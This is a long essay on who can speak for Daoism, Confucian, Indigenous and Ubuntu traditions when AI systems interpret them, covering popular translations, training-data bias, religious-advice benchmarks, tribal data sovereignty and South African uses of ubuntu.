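A priest's authority over ritual is hard to dispute. Suppose a woman in Taiwan tells a chatbot that her family is Daoist and asks what she should do for her father, who died that morning. A chatbot that draws only on the Daodejing and the Zhuangzi might tell her how Zhuangzi drummed on a tub and sang when his wife died, because he had come to see death as one more change. A Zhengyi priest would ask when her father was born and when he died, choose a day, and explain the rites that help his soul through the underworld. She needs a priest, and a good chatbot would tell her to call one.

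Ordination gives priests some authority over ethics too, since they accept precepts and a master or an association can discipline those who break them. But the long lists of precepts bind only the people who took them. Lay Daoists traditionally have a much shorter list, and few people of any tradition would dispute its rules against killing, stealing and lying. Priests also disagree. A Quanzhen nun and a married Zhengyi priest live by different rules on sex and family, and neither order has power over the other. A company that wanted to know how Daoists live should ask clergy from both orders.

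Ordained Daoists' claim to speak for the tradition is weakest over readers of the *Daodejing* who belong to no temple. The book's most influential philosophical commentary is by Wang Bi, a third-century official who was not a priest, and several emperors also wrote commentaries. Unordained readers can cite chapter 38, which calls ritual the thin husk of loyalty and trust, and the beginning of disorder. Priests can answer that the chapter criticizes Confucian ceremony and that Laozi himself later revealed the Daoist liturgies, but the second point will convince only people who already accept the revelation.

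Priests can also argue that people learn things from practice that they can't learn from commentary. In *How much can AI learn from the 'Tao Te Ching'?*, Chen (2026) interviewed the sinologist Misha Tadd for the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN. Tadd said that AI helps scholars compare translations but has no access to the lived, non-verbal experience at the heart of the *Tao Te Ching*. Such experience probably does help a reader, but that doesn't mean only the ordained can have it. Plenty of people meditate without joining an order.

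If a company called a robot's reward for low impact "Daoist", a priest could fairly object that the company had left out the precepts, the gods and the body. If the company instead called it "inspired by chapter 60 of the *Daodejing*", she could still object that the company had misread the chapter, but she would have to argue from the text, as Wang Bi did.

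## The case that no one needs to speak: open texts and popular Western versions

Many people have always read the *Daodejing* without a priest or professor to ask. Defenders of open interpretation think such readers need no permission. The classics are public, so anyone can check an interpretation against the text and judge it on its merits, whatever the interpreter's credentials. On this view, an AI developer needs good interpretations, which anyone may offer, rather than someone to speak for Daoism.

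The history of the *Daodejing*, also called the *Laozi*, supports them. The oldest surviving commentary, in a book named after the Legalist Han Fei, treats it as advice for rulers. The Celestial Masters found precepts in it, and Wang Bi found an account of how all things depend on a single source. The translator Brook Ziporyn, quoted in Shepherd Express' *Daodejing*, writes that the text "has always been famously susceptible to wildly divergent interpretations".

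Scholars with credentials have also made mistakes about the *Daodejing*, which better evidence corrected, whoever supplied it. In *Western Translations of the Laozi Daodejing*, the sinologist Richard John Lynn describes a Jesuit who in the 1720s translated eleven chapters into Latin because they suited a Christian reading. Chapter 14 gives three names to what people cannot see, hear or touch, and he took them for the Trinity. A century later Jean-Pierre Abel-Rémusat, the first professor of Chinese in Paris, thought the same three names together spelled "Jehovah". Stanislas Julien, who followed the Chinese commentaries, dropped the idea in his 1842 translation. In the 1880s Herbert Giles, another serious scholar, declared the whole book a forgery, but manuscripts that archaeologists have since dug up disproved his argument.

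But a reading can be useful without being accurate. The American translator Stephen Mitchell, who did not read Chinese, opens chapter 13 with "Success is as dangerous as failure". The Chinese is about the favour and disgrace a courtier receives from his lord. A student waiting for exam results can judge whether Mitchell's line comforts her, but not whether it is what the chapter means. Language Log's *Startling discrepancies in translations of the Lao Zi (Daode jing)*, by the sinologist Victor Mair, sets half a dozen versions of the chapter side by side, starting with Mitchell's. After reading the post, the critic Alan Jacobs concluded that he would have to give up his Daoist studies or learn Chinese.

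### Zen and Laozi in California

The popular Western versions owe much to D. T. Suzuki (1870–1966), a Japanese layman who had trained at a Zen monastery in Kamakura. He went to Illinois in 1897 and helped the publisher Paul Carus translate the *Laozi*. His later books made Zen famous in English. In them he presented it as a direct experience beyond doctrine, ritual and even religion. Anyone could in principle have this experience, so readers could feel close to Zen without joining a temple.

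Robert Sharf, a scholar of Buddhism, attacked this account in *The Zen of Japanese Nationalism* (1993). He argued that Suzuki's stress on pure experience came less from Zen monasteries than from modern philosophy, including William James's work, which Suzuki's friend Nishida Kitarō had absorbed. Monks in traditional training spent much of their time on ritual and scripture. Sharf also charged that Suzuki and his circle used this Zen to claim that Japan was spiritually superior to the West. Suzuki's defenders can answer that he had practised under recognised masters and that old Zen texts also prize sudden awakening. That makes his account one-sided rather than invented.

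Alan Watts, an English former Episcopal priest, took Suzuki's Zen to California when he moved there in 1951. He gave talks on a Berkeley radio station and began *The Way of Zen* (1957) with a chapter on Daoism, which he presented as the source of Zen. He called himself a philosophical entertainer and claimed no office. Benjamin Hoff's *The Tao of Pooh* (1982) reached still more people by presenting Winnie-the-Pooh as a natural master of *wu-wei*, in contrast to the clever Rabbit and the learned Owl. Mitchell cited fourteen years of Zen training as his qualification for his *Tao Te Ching* (1988), reasoning that the early Zen masters were Laozi's true heirs.

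Lynn counts more than 1,500 versions of the *Laozi*, over 450 of them in English, and says that most are paraphrases of earlier translations. He thinks these paraphrases outsell scholars' work because they remove whatever seems too Chinese, and because readers who know anything about Eastern thought probably know something about Zen. Lynn has himself translated the *Laozi* with Wang Bi's commentary, so his own version competes with the ones he criticizes. The sinologist Paul Goldin was harsher. According to Frog in Well's *Books with "Laozi" on the cover* (2016), he titled his attack on Mitchell, the novelist Ursula Le Guin and two others "Those Who Don't Know Speak", a play on a line from chapter 56.

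In 2024 the Taiwanese translation scholar Chen Chih-hung defended Le Guin's version as part of the long history of *Laozi* interpretation and its spread around the world. The best case for openness is that Le Guin, like Wang Bi, restated an old book for her own time, and her readers can compare her version with any other. Unlike Wang Bi, though, she could not read the original Chinese.

Programmers picked up both traditions early. Steve Jobs studied with the Zen priest Kobun Chino. Geoffrey James's *The Tao of Programming* (1987) retold the *Laozi* and the *Zhuangzi* as jokes about software. In *The Codeless Code*, Qi's website of imitation Zen stories, a master tells a novice that both writing code and not writing it are the Way.

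### The Way of Code

The record producer Rick Rubin belongs to this line. He says on the website of his publisher, Canongate, that he found Mitchell's version at the Bodhi Tree bookshop in Los Angeles and that his life "has never been quite the same". In 2025 he and Anthropic released *The Way of Code*, an adaptation of all 81 chapters. Its subject is "vibe coding", a term the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined that February for describing a program to an AI system and accepting the code it writes. According to MusicRadar's *Art creation always starts with a prompt, a seed*, Anthropic's Claude supplied animations that appear beside the verses and that visitors can alter.

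The designer Frank Chimero (2025), in *Beyond the Machine*, reproduced Rubin's chapter 47. The table compares it with D. C. Lau's scholarly translation and shows where Rubin's wording had appeared before:

| D. C. Lau (1963) | Rick Rubin (2025) | Closest earlier version |
|---|---|---|
| "Without stirring abroad One can know the whole world" | "Without going outside, you may know the whole world" | Gia-fu Feng and Jane English (1972), same words |
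| "The further one goes The less one knows" | "The further you travel, the less you know" | Feng and English, nearly the same |
| No such line | "The more you know, the less you understand" | Mitchell (1988), same words |
| "the sage" | "The Vibe Coder" | None |
| "Accomplishes without having to act" | "accomplishes all without doing a thing" | Mitchell, "achieves without doing a thing" |

Almost everything in the chapter except its subject therefore comes from two popular English versions. Feng, who was born in Shanghai and taught at the Esalen Institute in California, could read the original. The line about knowing more and understanding less is Mitchell's and has no match in the Chinese text.

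Replacing the sage with a vibe coder also changes the advice. The sage of the *Laozi* is usually someone who governs, or could. An early commentary explains that he knows other families by knowing his own. The *Han Feizi* illustrates the chapter with a nobleman so absorbed in planning a revolt that he leaned on the sharp end of his riding goad and did not notice the blood. The lesson is that a mind fixed on distant things neglects what is near. By that standard, a vibe coder who never looks at his own code resembles the nobleman more than the sage. In the last line, "accomplishes without having to act" is a paradox when it describes a ruler, but it is literally true of someone whose software does the work.

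Chimero complained that *wu-wei* had been "hollowed out and recast as dependency", and called the project a marketing stunt. Rubin defends it by analogy with punk rock, which let people with something to say make music after learning three chords. *The AI vibe coding as punk rock gambit is frankly bleak* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports this defence and answers that finding the expression is itself the creative act. The column also says the book was made through AI prompts, whereas Chimero notes that Rubin says he wrote the verses himself.

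Popular versions have blurred the original even for critics and promoters. The same columnist calls the *Tao Te Ching* one of Zen Buddhism's central texts. *Vibe Coding Is the Punk Rock of Software*, from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gives the book's age as 3,000 years, although the highest scholarly estimate Lynn cites for its core is about 2,600.

AI coding assistants can now look up Rubin's 81 chapters through *The Way of Code*, a free package by the programmer mgd1984. The package also includes a summary in five "pillars", such as "flow over force". That summary is based on Rubin, who drew on Mitchell, who drew on other people's translations.

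### How training text decides

Most models don't need such a package, because popular Daoism is already in the text they learn from. The most common explanation of an idea in that text has the most influence on what they write. Suppose that ninety of every hundred English passages about *wu-wei* describe it as going with the flow, and ten discuss government, precepts or Wang Bi. A model that learned these proportions would give the first explanation about nine times in ten, even though nobody at the company had decided what *wu-wei* means. Human feedback could push that figure higher, since raters tend to like clear, familiar answers.

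Developers remove duplicate pages from training text, but this may favour the paraphrases. A filter that deletes the hundredth copy of Legge's translation will usually keep a hundred paraphrases that word the chapter differently. Wang Bi's commentary is free online in Chinese, but its few English translations are mostly under copyright. A model may therefore be able to explain Wang Bi when asked but leave him out of its usual answer in English. Outsiders can only guess how often this happens.

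### What the tests cover

The benchmark *FaithfulBench* (Kadous, Olsen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing how models treat Daoists. It contains dilemmas written in the voice of believers from seven religious traditions, including 48 for Taoism and 52 for Buddhism, and a secular set for comparison. Five models answered each dilemma under three conditions: with no information about the user's faith, with one line naming it, and with a one-page guide to it. The user then pushed back in one of six ways, such as flattery or insistence. Two AI systems, one of them also among the five tested, scored the advice from −1 (against the tradition) to +1 (what a wise companion of that tradition would endorse).

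When the models were not told the user's faith, they averaged +0.45 on the Buddhist, Taoist and secular dilemmas together, against −0.03 for Catholics and Sunni Muslims. With the guide, the average for the first three rose to +0.85. Kadous and colleagues attribute the gap to what they call a secular therapeutic default, in which models favour personal choice, boundaries and relief from guilt. Taoist counsel seldom conflicts with this default, so the models can give advice that suits a Taoist without knowing anything about Taoism. Qwen3-235B, the only Chinese model of the five, came last and scored below zero on every tradition when it was not told the user's faith.

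The high Taoist score depends on how the benchmark defines Taoism, which it bases on the *Tao Te Ching* alone. A language model drafted the material under human direction. Specialists audited the Sunni, Jewish and Catholic sets but not the Taoist one. A Zhengyi priest could object that a test built on the 180 precepts would have been more demanding. All the dilemmas were in English.

No published test seems to put the same questions about Daoism, Zen or Confucianism to the same models in English and in Chinese. The nearest is *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025), which gave two standard questionnaires on morality and values to ten Chinese and ten American models and compared their answers with those of thousands of people in both countries. All twenty models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. Asking in Chinese, or telling a model to answer as a Chinese person, reduced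 this tendency only slightly. The study measured values, not knowledge of the classics, but it gives a reason to doubt that people can avoid the English-language picture of Daoism by asking in Chinese.

### When copies of Claude talk to each other

When two copies of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 talked without a task, they moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to what the company called "spiritual bliss", according to the model's May 2025 system card, or technical report. The forum user nightpool quoted a passage in which Anthropic described Sanskrit, emoji and silence in the form of empty space. The themes were often associated with Buddhism and "other Eastern traditions", though the copies almost never mentioned supernatural beings. *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state* reproduces a sample in which they exchange "Namaste", a Hindu greeting, and then fall silent.

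Nautilus quoted Anthropic as saying the pattern "emerged without intentional training". *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) reports that it appeared in more than 90 per cent of Claude's conversations with itself. *Why Are These AI Chatbots Blissing Out?* reports that it also appeared within 50 turns in about 13 per cent of automated safety tests, where models had particular tasks or roles. In Asterisk magazine's *Claude Finds God*, Anthropic's Sam Bowman said bliss was the default outcome, especially for Opus, unless the prompt steered the conversation elsewhere.

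Ko and Geiping repeat an explanation they credit to the blogger Scott Alexander, who discussed the state in *The Claude Bliss Attractor* on Astral Codex Ten. Each copy returns a slightly stronger version of the other's warmth, and the effect compounds. If every message were 5 per cent more rapturous than the last, the sixtieth would be nearly nineteen times as rapturous as the start of the conversation. This explains why the talk escalates, but not why it moves toward Sanskrit and silence rather than, for example, Lutheran hymns.

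Later work found the pattern in other companies' models. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, had seven models talk to themselves for 60 messages, five times each, starting from "Hello!" and a prompt that left them free to explore. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B reached the spiritual phases within the first half of the conversation and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not. One weakness is that Claude Sonnet 4.5 classified the conversations, including its own.

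The models then answered a survey with their conversations still in context. They agreed more that truth is relative and that nature is conscious, and less that the world is a mechanism. They also gave more safe answers to harmful requests. Lopez-Sola and colleagues do not attribute this to the bliss, because the blissful and the other conversations came largely from different models, and because a conversation about arithmetic also made DeepSeek safer.

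The transcripts resemble Suzuki's Zen as Sharf described it, an experience without monastery or ritual. That is a reason to suspect that the pattern comes from popular spiritual writing, but nobody has traced it to particular training text. Two of the four models that produced blissful transcripts are Chinese, so the pattern does not depend on an American developer. A run that began in Chinese might show whether the copies still use "Namaste" or use the language of Chinese temples instead.

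### English and the other readings

The strongest objection to openness is that, without an official interpreter, whoever publishes most in English has the most influence. Readings are judged on their merits only if someone compares them, and a model in training mostly absorbs them in proportion to how often they appear. Priests in Taiwan who teach by word of mouth contribute almost nothing to the training data, while readers have been quoting Hoff's *The Tao of Pooh* for more than forty years. Academic AI ethics may have a similar bias toward a few philosophers who write in English.

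Defenders reply that the remedy is more publishing. Scholarly translations can sell too. Robert Henricks told Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *Lost in the Translations* (1998) that royalties from his had bought him a Mazda Miata. An official interpreter with the power to remove *The Tao of Pooh* from training text could also remove Le Guin's version, or the passages of *Mencius* about tyrants. Lopez-Sola and colleagues supply another argument, that a prompt drawing on a tradition can work without a religious authority's approval. They gave models a 171-word prompt about mindfulness, emptiness, non-duality and boundless care, and the models gave more safe answers without refusing many more harmless requests.

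The prompt's success shows that borrowed ideas can be useful, but it does not show whether the borrowing is faithful to Buddhism. The reply about publishing is good for readers, who can buy Henricks as well as Hoff. It is weaker for chatbots, whose users usually see one answer and seldom learn which version it draws on. Project Gutenberg has a free "minimalist" translation of the *Dao De Jing* that marks which words are exact, which are interpretation, and what the translator added or left out. A chatbot that quoted Rubin's chapter 47 could do the same, and tell the user that Rubin's vibe coder is a sage in the Chinese text.

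## The case for Indigenous peoples' own governments and data bodies

Anyone can interpret the *Daodejing* because the book has been public for more than two thousand years, but many Indigenous teachings were never public in that way. Navajo families, for example, traditionally tell Coyote stories only in winter. If a chatbot told one in July, a folklorist might confirm that every detail was right, but a Navajo elder could still object that nobody should tell it in summer.

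The case for Indigenous authority is that a people with its own government and its own rules about who may share what should decide how others use its knowledge. The claim depends on jurisdiction, which is a government's recognised power over a territory and its members, and on the people's consent, which outsiders need and an elected council can refuse on the people's behalf. It does not depend on scholarship. *The Protection That Tribal Nations' Data Needs*, a 2026 opinion article in *Governing*, extends the claim to how others interpret tribal data as well as how they collect and store it.

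### Four instruments

Indigenous peoples and their allies have written this claim into several documents:

| Instrument | What a people may do | What others should not do |
|---|---|---|
| UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007) | Control and develop its heritage and traditional knowledge (Article 31) | States should not adopt laws that affect a people without first seeking its consent (Article 19) |
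| OCAP principles, Canada (1998) | Own information about itself, control its use, see it wherever others keep it, and hold it physically | Researchers should not treat the information as theirs to share or reuse |
| CARE principles (2018) | Decide how others use its data, and benefit from that use | Data holders should not release data merely because openness is good for science |
| Principles of Te Mana Raraunga, a Māori data network (2018) | Decide which Māori data is open (*noa*) and which is restricted (*tapu*) | Organisations should not store Māori data abroad if they can store it in New Zealand |

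The Declaration's standard is free, prior and informed consent. People must be able to agree or refuse without pressure, before anything starts, and with a clear idea of what will happen. Article 11 applies the standard to culture and asks states to provide redress for intellectual, religious and spiritual property that others took without consent. But the Declaration is not a treaty, and its duties fall on states. If a company scraped a people's recordings from the web, the people would need its national government to act. Some governments also hold that they must seek consent but may go ahead if they don't get it.

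First Nations, the largest of Canada's three recognised Indigenous groups, developed the principles of ownership, control, access and possession (OCAP) while running their own health survey. The First Nations Information Governance Centre's brochure *Understanding the First Nations Principles of OCAP* (2020) explains that no Western law or concept recognises a community's rights in information. Privacy law protects individuals, and copyright usually belongs to whoever wrote the book or made the recording. OCAP treats a First Nation as the steward of its information, as it is of its land. ARMA Magazine's *Respecting First Nations Data Sovereignty in Records and Information Management* adds that each nation decides how to exercise this right under its own laws.

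The CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics) respond to the open-data movement, under whose FAIR principles scientists should make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. Suppose a university holds interviews from the 1960s in which elders describe medicinal plants. Under FAIR alone, it would catalogue the interviews and make them easy to reuse, and an AI developer could train on them. Under CARE, it would first ask the elders' people, who could agree, set conditions or refuse. *The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* (Carroll, Garba and colleagues, 2020) counts oral histories, clan knowledge and knowledge of the land as data, along with census and health records.

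These bodies do not all have the same standing. The First Nations centre has a mandate from the chiefs of the Assembly of First Nations. Academics and practitioners drafted CARE at a workshop in Botswana in November 2018, and Te Mana Raraunga is a network, not a tribal government. Their principles are good guides to what a people can demand, but a developer who follows CARE fully still needs permission from the people concerned.

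### Te Hiku Media and Māori speech

Te Hiku Media, a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, belongs to five Māori tribes, or *iwi*. According to the IBR's *Teaching the machines to speak*, Te Hiku had digitised thousands of hours of songs, speeches and interviews with native speakers by 2017. Transcribing them by hand was slow and expensive, so Te Hiku and the company Dragonfly Data Science set out to build a speech recogniser.

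A speech recogniser learns from recordings matched with text, so in 2018 Te Hiku asked the public to read Māori phrases aloud on a website, and made it a competition between groups. About 2,500 people recorded some 300 hours in ten days. The contributors knew who was asking for the recordings, and most of them probably had a stake in the survival of the language.

Te Hiku then had to decide who else could use the material. Its *Kaitiakitanga License*, named after the word for guardianship, makes the broadcaster the guardian of the recordings people share with it. Te Hiku refused ordinary open access because most Indigenous people lack the resources to benefit from public goods. A large company could turn free recordings into a product within weeks, while a Māori school could do little with them. In *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* (2022), Te Hiku Media promised to give priority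 to Indigenous communities and groups that support them.

In September 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech model trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. Business Day's *Indigenous groups in New Zealand and US take issue with some AI* (2023) put the Māori share at 1,381 hours, about 0.2 per cent of the total but more than four times what Te Hiku's volunteers had recorded. Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues (2023) responded on behalf of Te Hiku's language project in *OpenAI’s Whisper is another case study in Colonisation*. In a blog post that year, Simon Willison picked out their main questions: where the Indigenous data came from, who gave access to it, and who gave anyone the right to build and openly release a model from it.

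Te Hiku objected to Whisper on ethical grounds, not because it was bad at Māori. According to Best of AI's *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in colonisation*, a machine-written summary of the post, Te Hiku retrained Whisper on its own recordings and got much better transcripts, but still would not use the result because of the ethical implications and the possible harm to Indigenous languages.

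Defenders of Whisper can say that the audio was already on the web and that OpenAI gave the model away, so a Māori learner in Sydney can now transcribe her grandmother's stories for free. Te Hiku's supporters can answer that a speaker who puts a recording online for listeners has not agreed to its use in training AI, and that any company can use the free model to sell Māori lessons back to Māori. The point about companies is a prediction, and nothing in the dispute shows how often it has come true. The objection about consent holds whatever Whisper's benefits, because taking something without asking can wrong people even if they later find the result useful.

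Māori also disagree about who should be the guardian. The ethicist Karaitiana Taiuru, who told Business Day that data is "like our land and natural resources", proposed five other licences based on Te Hiku's. Taiuru (2021) complains in *Māori Data Sovereignty Licences* that discussion of the subject has ignored traditional Māori models of ownership and relied on Eurocentric views of Māori society. His licences recognise He Whakaputanga, the 1835 declaration of independence, which said that sovereign power belonged to the hereditary chiefs acting together. On that view, the authority a licence protects belongs to the chiefs and their tribes, and a broadcaster such as Te Hiku could hold it only on their behalf.

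### What tribal governments have decided

In August 2025 the Cherokee Nation, in Oklahoma, adopted its first AI policy. Anadisgoi's *Cherokee Nation signs first AI policy, vows to protect language, culture* lists approved uses such as drafting messages and writing code. The policy forbids any use without quality review, and anything involving the Cherokee language needs the backing of fluent speakers. A committee can approve, limit or ban particular tools. Marketplace's *How tribal governments are exploring AI use and regulation* (2025) reported that staff were proud of using AI and a 3D printer to make turtle-shell shakers for children's stomp dances.

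The policy rests on an official interpretation of Cherokee ethics. In *Report of the Artificial Intelligence, Data Sovereignty, and Cybersecurity Task Force*, Starr, Bunch and colleagues apply three Cherokee community values to technology. From one of them, "Be stingy with one another's existence, like a mother with child", they derive a duty to protect citizens' data. A Cherokee elder might think this reads too much into the saying, and the nine officials on the task force were mostly lawyers, administrators and technology managers. But they answered to an elected chief, so their interpretation has a kind of standing that no scholar's reading of Mencius has. Most of the practical advice is less distinctive, such as adopting a risk framework from the US government.

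*Cherokee Nation prepares for the future* (Hoskin, 2025) describes the policy as a framework for the nation's employees and contractors, so it binds few people. Hoskin, the principal chief, cannot stop a San Francisco company from training on Cherokee text. The nation has more power as a customer, and the task force recommended a questionnaire that would make AI vendors explain where their data comes from. It noted that staff were already using AI note-taking tools with no assurance that the vendors respected the nation's sovereignty.

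Several nations have gone further and restricted data centres. In March 2026 the Seminole Nation of Oklahoma voted 24 to 0 for a moratorium on generative AI and very large data centres. Wilkins reported in *Seminole Nation Becomes First Indigenous Group to Ban Planet-Cooking Data Centers* that a startup had asked the nation to sign a non-disclosure agreement along with a letter of intent. Such secrecy makes informed consent impossible for anyone outside the negotiations. The plan collapsed after a council member told a public assembly about it.

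The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, in North Carolina, followed in May with an indefinite moratorium on data centers, passed 11 to 0. The ordinance states that "our water is sacred and should not be used for this purpose" (McKie 2026, *Dinilawigi approves indefinite moratorium on data centers*). One representative said that voting against it would mean going against who they were as Cherokee people. The councillors decided what their tradition requires of AI and made that decision law, which no Confucian body can do for all Confucians.

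However, the law applies only within the nation's jurisdiction. In August the Cherokee Nation barred very large data centres from land that it owns or that the US government holds in trust, but its reservation also contains a great deal of private land. Thompson (2026) explained in *Cherokee Nation Reviews Data Center Policy Following Task Force Report* that on private land the nation can do no more than withhold its support from developers who do not consult it properly.

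### A group that refused to speak for anyone

The best-known Indigenous statement on AI came from individuals, not governments. In 2019 the Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Working Group held two workshops in Hawaiʻi. Thirty-five people accepted invitations, including members of Māori, Lakota, Cree, Crow, Samoan and several Aboriginal Australian communities. The organisers chose them for their professional interests and also considered gender, geography and career stage. *Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Position Paper* (Lewis 2020) collects the results, including essays, a short story and a design for an app.

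The contributors say there is no single Indigenous perspective, because each people's knowledge grew out of a particular territory. They add that none of them speaks for their own community, let alone for Indigenous peoples in general. So in their seven guidelines they tell developers to work with specific communities and to let those communities make the decisions about data. They write that the paper is no substitute for a relationship with such a community.

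The artist Suzanne Kite used the steps for building a Lakota sweat lodge to work out how someone might build a computer ethically, starting with the stones and metals that go into it. One team designed an app that recognises an object in a photograph and gives its Hawaiian name. Several contributors asked whether a people should count AI systems as kin, and left each community to answer through its own protocols. A developer could learn a lot from these ideas but could not cite them as permission.

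One of the app's engineers, Michael Running Wolf, is Northern Cheyenne. On 6 October 2026 the Northern Cheyenne Tribal Council unanimously banned data centres on tribal land, according to Buffalo's Fire's *Data center developments banned by Northern Cheyenne Tribal Council* (2026). An AI company might well get more useful advice on speech recognition from Running Wolf than from the council, but it has to ask the council whether it may build on the reservation.

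### Hard cases

Sometimes a people has more than one authority. Around 2020, most of the elected councils of the Wet'suwet'en, in British Columbia, had signed agreements with a gas pipeline company, but hereditary chiefs refused, saying the land was theirs to protect. The chiefs' offices are much older than the elected councils, which Canada created by statute. An AI company that wanted recordings of Wet'suwet'en songs could face the same split, and the family that owns a song might not accept a council's signature. The Cherokee policy avoids part of this problem by giving fluent speakers a say over the language, whatever the chief prefers.

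Elected leaders and voters can disagree too. On 3 October 2026 the Cheyenne and Arapaho Tribes of Oklahoma approved a three-year ban on data centres by 261 votes to 83. Their governor, Reggie Wassana, had argued for building them, saying that payments to members could help with the cost of food and gas. KGOU's *Cheyenne and Arapaho Tribes institute 3-year data center ban* (2026) reported that any enrolled member over 18 could vote at the meeting. A company that had consulted only the governor would have misjudged the tribes' position.

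But only 344 people voted, in a nation with well over 10,000 members. Most Native Americans live outside reservations, and someone working in Denver may be unable to attend. Others have parents from two nations and qualify for membership in neither. Urban Indian clinics and associations know these people well, but Carroll and colleagues distinguish such organisations from nations, which alone hold inherent sovereignty. The distinction makes sense if a developer asks each body about the matters it is responsible for. For example, patients at a Denver clinic can say what they want from a health chatbot, and their nations can say whether it may use ceremonial knowledge.

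Some knowledge may not be for sharing at all. In 1904 a US government bureau published Matilda Coxe Stevenson's long account of the Zuni of New Mexico, which describes in detail ceremonies that the Zuni restrict to initiates. The book is out of copyright, so a developer can lawfully train on it, and the Zuni council cannot recall it. The developer could still remove it from the training data or teach the model not to repeat those passages. But someone must first identify them, and a detailed list would itself reveal secrets, so Zuni reviewers would have to do the work and keep the list. The model should then tell users that the Zuni keep the subject private, because users might take an omission to mean that there was nothing to know.

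### Could Confucians do the same?

The model depends on things that Confucianism lacks. The Cheyenne and Arapaho can count 261 votes because they have a roll of members. Confucians have no such roll, and many people in East Asia who honour their parents in recognisably Confucian ways would not call themselves Confucian. In Carroll and colleagues' terms, Confucians are stakeholders. A state could claim to be their government, and China's comes closest, but its filters give companies a reason to avoid Mencius's views on tyrants. No one could now restrict access to the *Analects*, which scholars across Asia and Europe have copied, printed and translated for centuries.

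Parts of the model would work for smaller groups. Indonesia's Confucian council could set conditions for recordings of its services. Daoist masters already withhold some texts and rites from people they have not ordained, much as Indigenous elders do, and they could refuse to let a developer photograph a ritual manual. A classics school with years of recorded lectures could adopt a licence like Te Hiku's and decide whether an AI company may train on its teachers' voices. None of these groups could stop an AI company from training on *Mencius* or publishing its own interpretation of it.

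## Who interprets Ubuntu

Ubuntu has no council or scripture to settle its meaning. It is primarily a word that millions of people use in ordinary speech, and it became known abroad later, mostly through philosophers, clergy and judges. In *Ubuntu and Restorative Justice*, the Danish philosopher Christian Gade (2013) traced how its use changed by searching millions of digitised books and interviewing South Africans.

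### How a word became a philosophy

Gade found 31 texts from before 1950 that contain the word "ubuntu", the oldest from 1846. They describe it as a personal quality, such as "humanity", "goodness of nature" or "good moral disposition". As far as he could tell, people of European descent wrote all of them, so even the early written record shows what outsiders, many of them missionaries, understood the people around them to mean by the word.

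In 1963 the South African writer Jordan Ngubane called ubuntu a philosophy of life. The first book about it appeared in 1980, as white-ruled Rhodesia became Zimbabwe. In it, Stanlake and Tommie Samkange called their version "Hunhuism or Ubuntuism" (*hunhu* is the Shona equivalent) and drew policies from it, including a government of national unity and protection for communal land. Stanlake Samkange recalled young Zimbabweans sneering at the idea. He replied that intellectuals had a duty to distil their grandfathers' philosophy and set it out for the world.

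The proverb about becoming a person through other people came into the definition later still. The earliest text Gade found that connects it with ubuntu dates from 1992 and concerns the humiliation of black passengers in taxis. A year later Augustine Shutte, a South African philosopher of British descent, published a book about the proverb. Gade found the word "ubuntu" in only one sentence of it, but the American edition of 1995 had a new foreword that presented it as a book about ubuntu. Shutte later told Gade he could not remember where he had first heard the word.

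The definition of ubuntu that most writers on AI begin with became standard in print only in the 1990s, when South Africans wanted an African argument against apartheid's separation of people. Gade compares this with Julius Nyerere's *ujamaa*, the "familyhood" that Tanzania's first president presented as a return to traditional socialism. Printed books don't record what people had long said to one another, though, and the older idea of ubuntu as a good quality may always have implied an ethic.

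### The archbishop and the judges

South Africa's interim constitution of 1993 ended by declaring "a need for ubuntu but not for victimisation". Himonga, Taylor and Pope (2013) call the passage historic, partly because its drafters were the first in the country's modern history to include a traditional African concept. The drafters did not define ubuntu. When Gade asked how the word got in, a former member of parliament checked with people who had taken part in the negotiations, but they could not remember. The word does not appear in the permanent constitution of 1996.

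The same passage provided for amnesty for political crimes. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission, under Archbishop Desmond Tutu, could grant it to perpetrators who met certain conditions. Tutu argued in *No Future Without Forgiveness* (1999) that amnesty suited the African worldview he called ubuntu. He wrote that even apartheid's supporters were its victims, because people who dehumanise others dehumanise themselves. Ubuntu as Tutu describes it requires a readiness to forgive and is hard to separate from his Christianity. Khoza Mgojo, a church leader who served on the commission, told Gade that people must forgive because God forgives them.

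The courts took up the word in a case about two men whose gang had killed four people while robbing a security van. The Constitutional Court of South Africa's *The State versus T Makwanyane and M Mchunu* (1995) abolished the death penalty for murder, and four judges explained how ubuntu bore on the question:

| Judge | What ubuntu means | What follows for executions |
|---|---|---|
| Pius Langa | Respect that each person owes and is owed; another's life is worth at least as much as one's own | The state should teach respect for life by example |
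| Tholie Madala | Humaneness, social justice and fairness | Execution gives up on reforming the offender |
| Ismail Mahomed | An instinctive love of other people, which they return | Execution treats the offender as beyond humanity |
| Yvonne Mokgoro | Solidarity, compassion, dignity and conformity to basic norms | Execution uses a person as a tool of crime control |

The judges had little evidence of what ubuntu meant to the people who lived by it. A lawyer for the Black Advocates Forum told them they could not decide without hearing the views of the black majority. Madala answered that courts do not follow public opinion, though he agreed that they needed more research into African legal traditions. Mokgoro regretted that nobody had properly argued the point. She cited a management book by Lovemore Mbigi and Jenny Maree for part of her definition. The Truth Commission's report, in SABC's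 online copy, later quoted the judges to explain the constitution's commitment to ubuntu.

By 2012 the Constitutional Court had mentioned ubuntu in 22 cases. In one of them, in 2011, it referred readers to three academic articles, including Gade's.

### Speakers and politicians

Gade's interviews, from 2008 to 2010, show what the word means to some of the people who use it. Cecil Mlanjeni, a victim of apartheid-era abuses, explained ubuntu by describing a stranger who has lost his way. You show him the road or take him there, and if you have no transport you ask somebody who does. Cecilia Hlokofa's husband died and her arm was broken in an attack on their township. She said ubuntu meant staying calm and offering an apology even to someone who had wronged her and never apologised.

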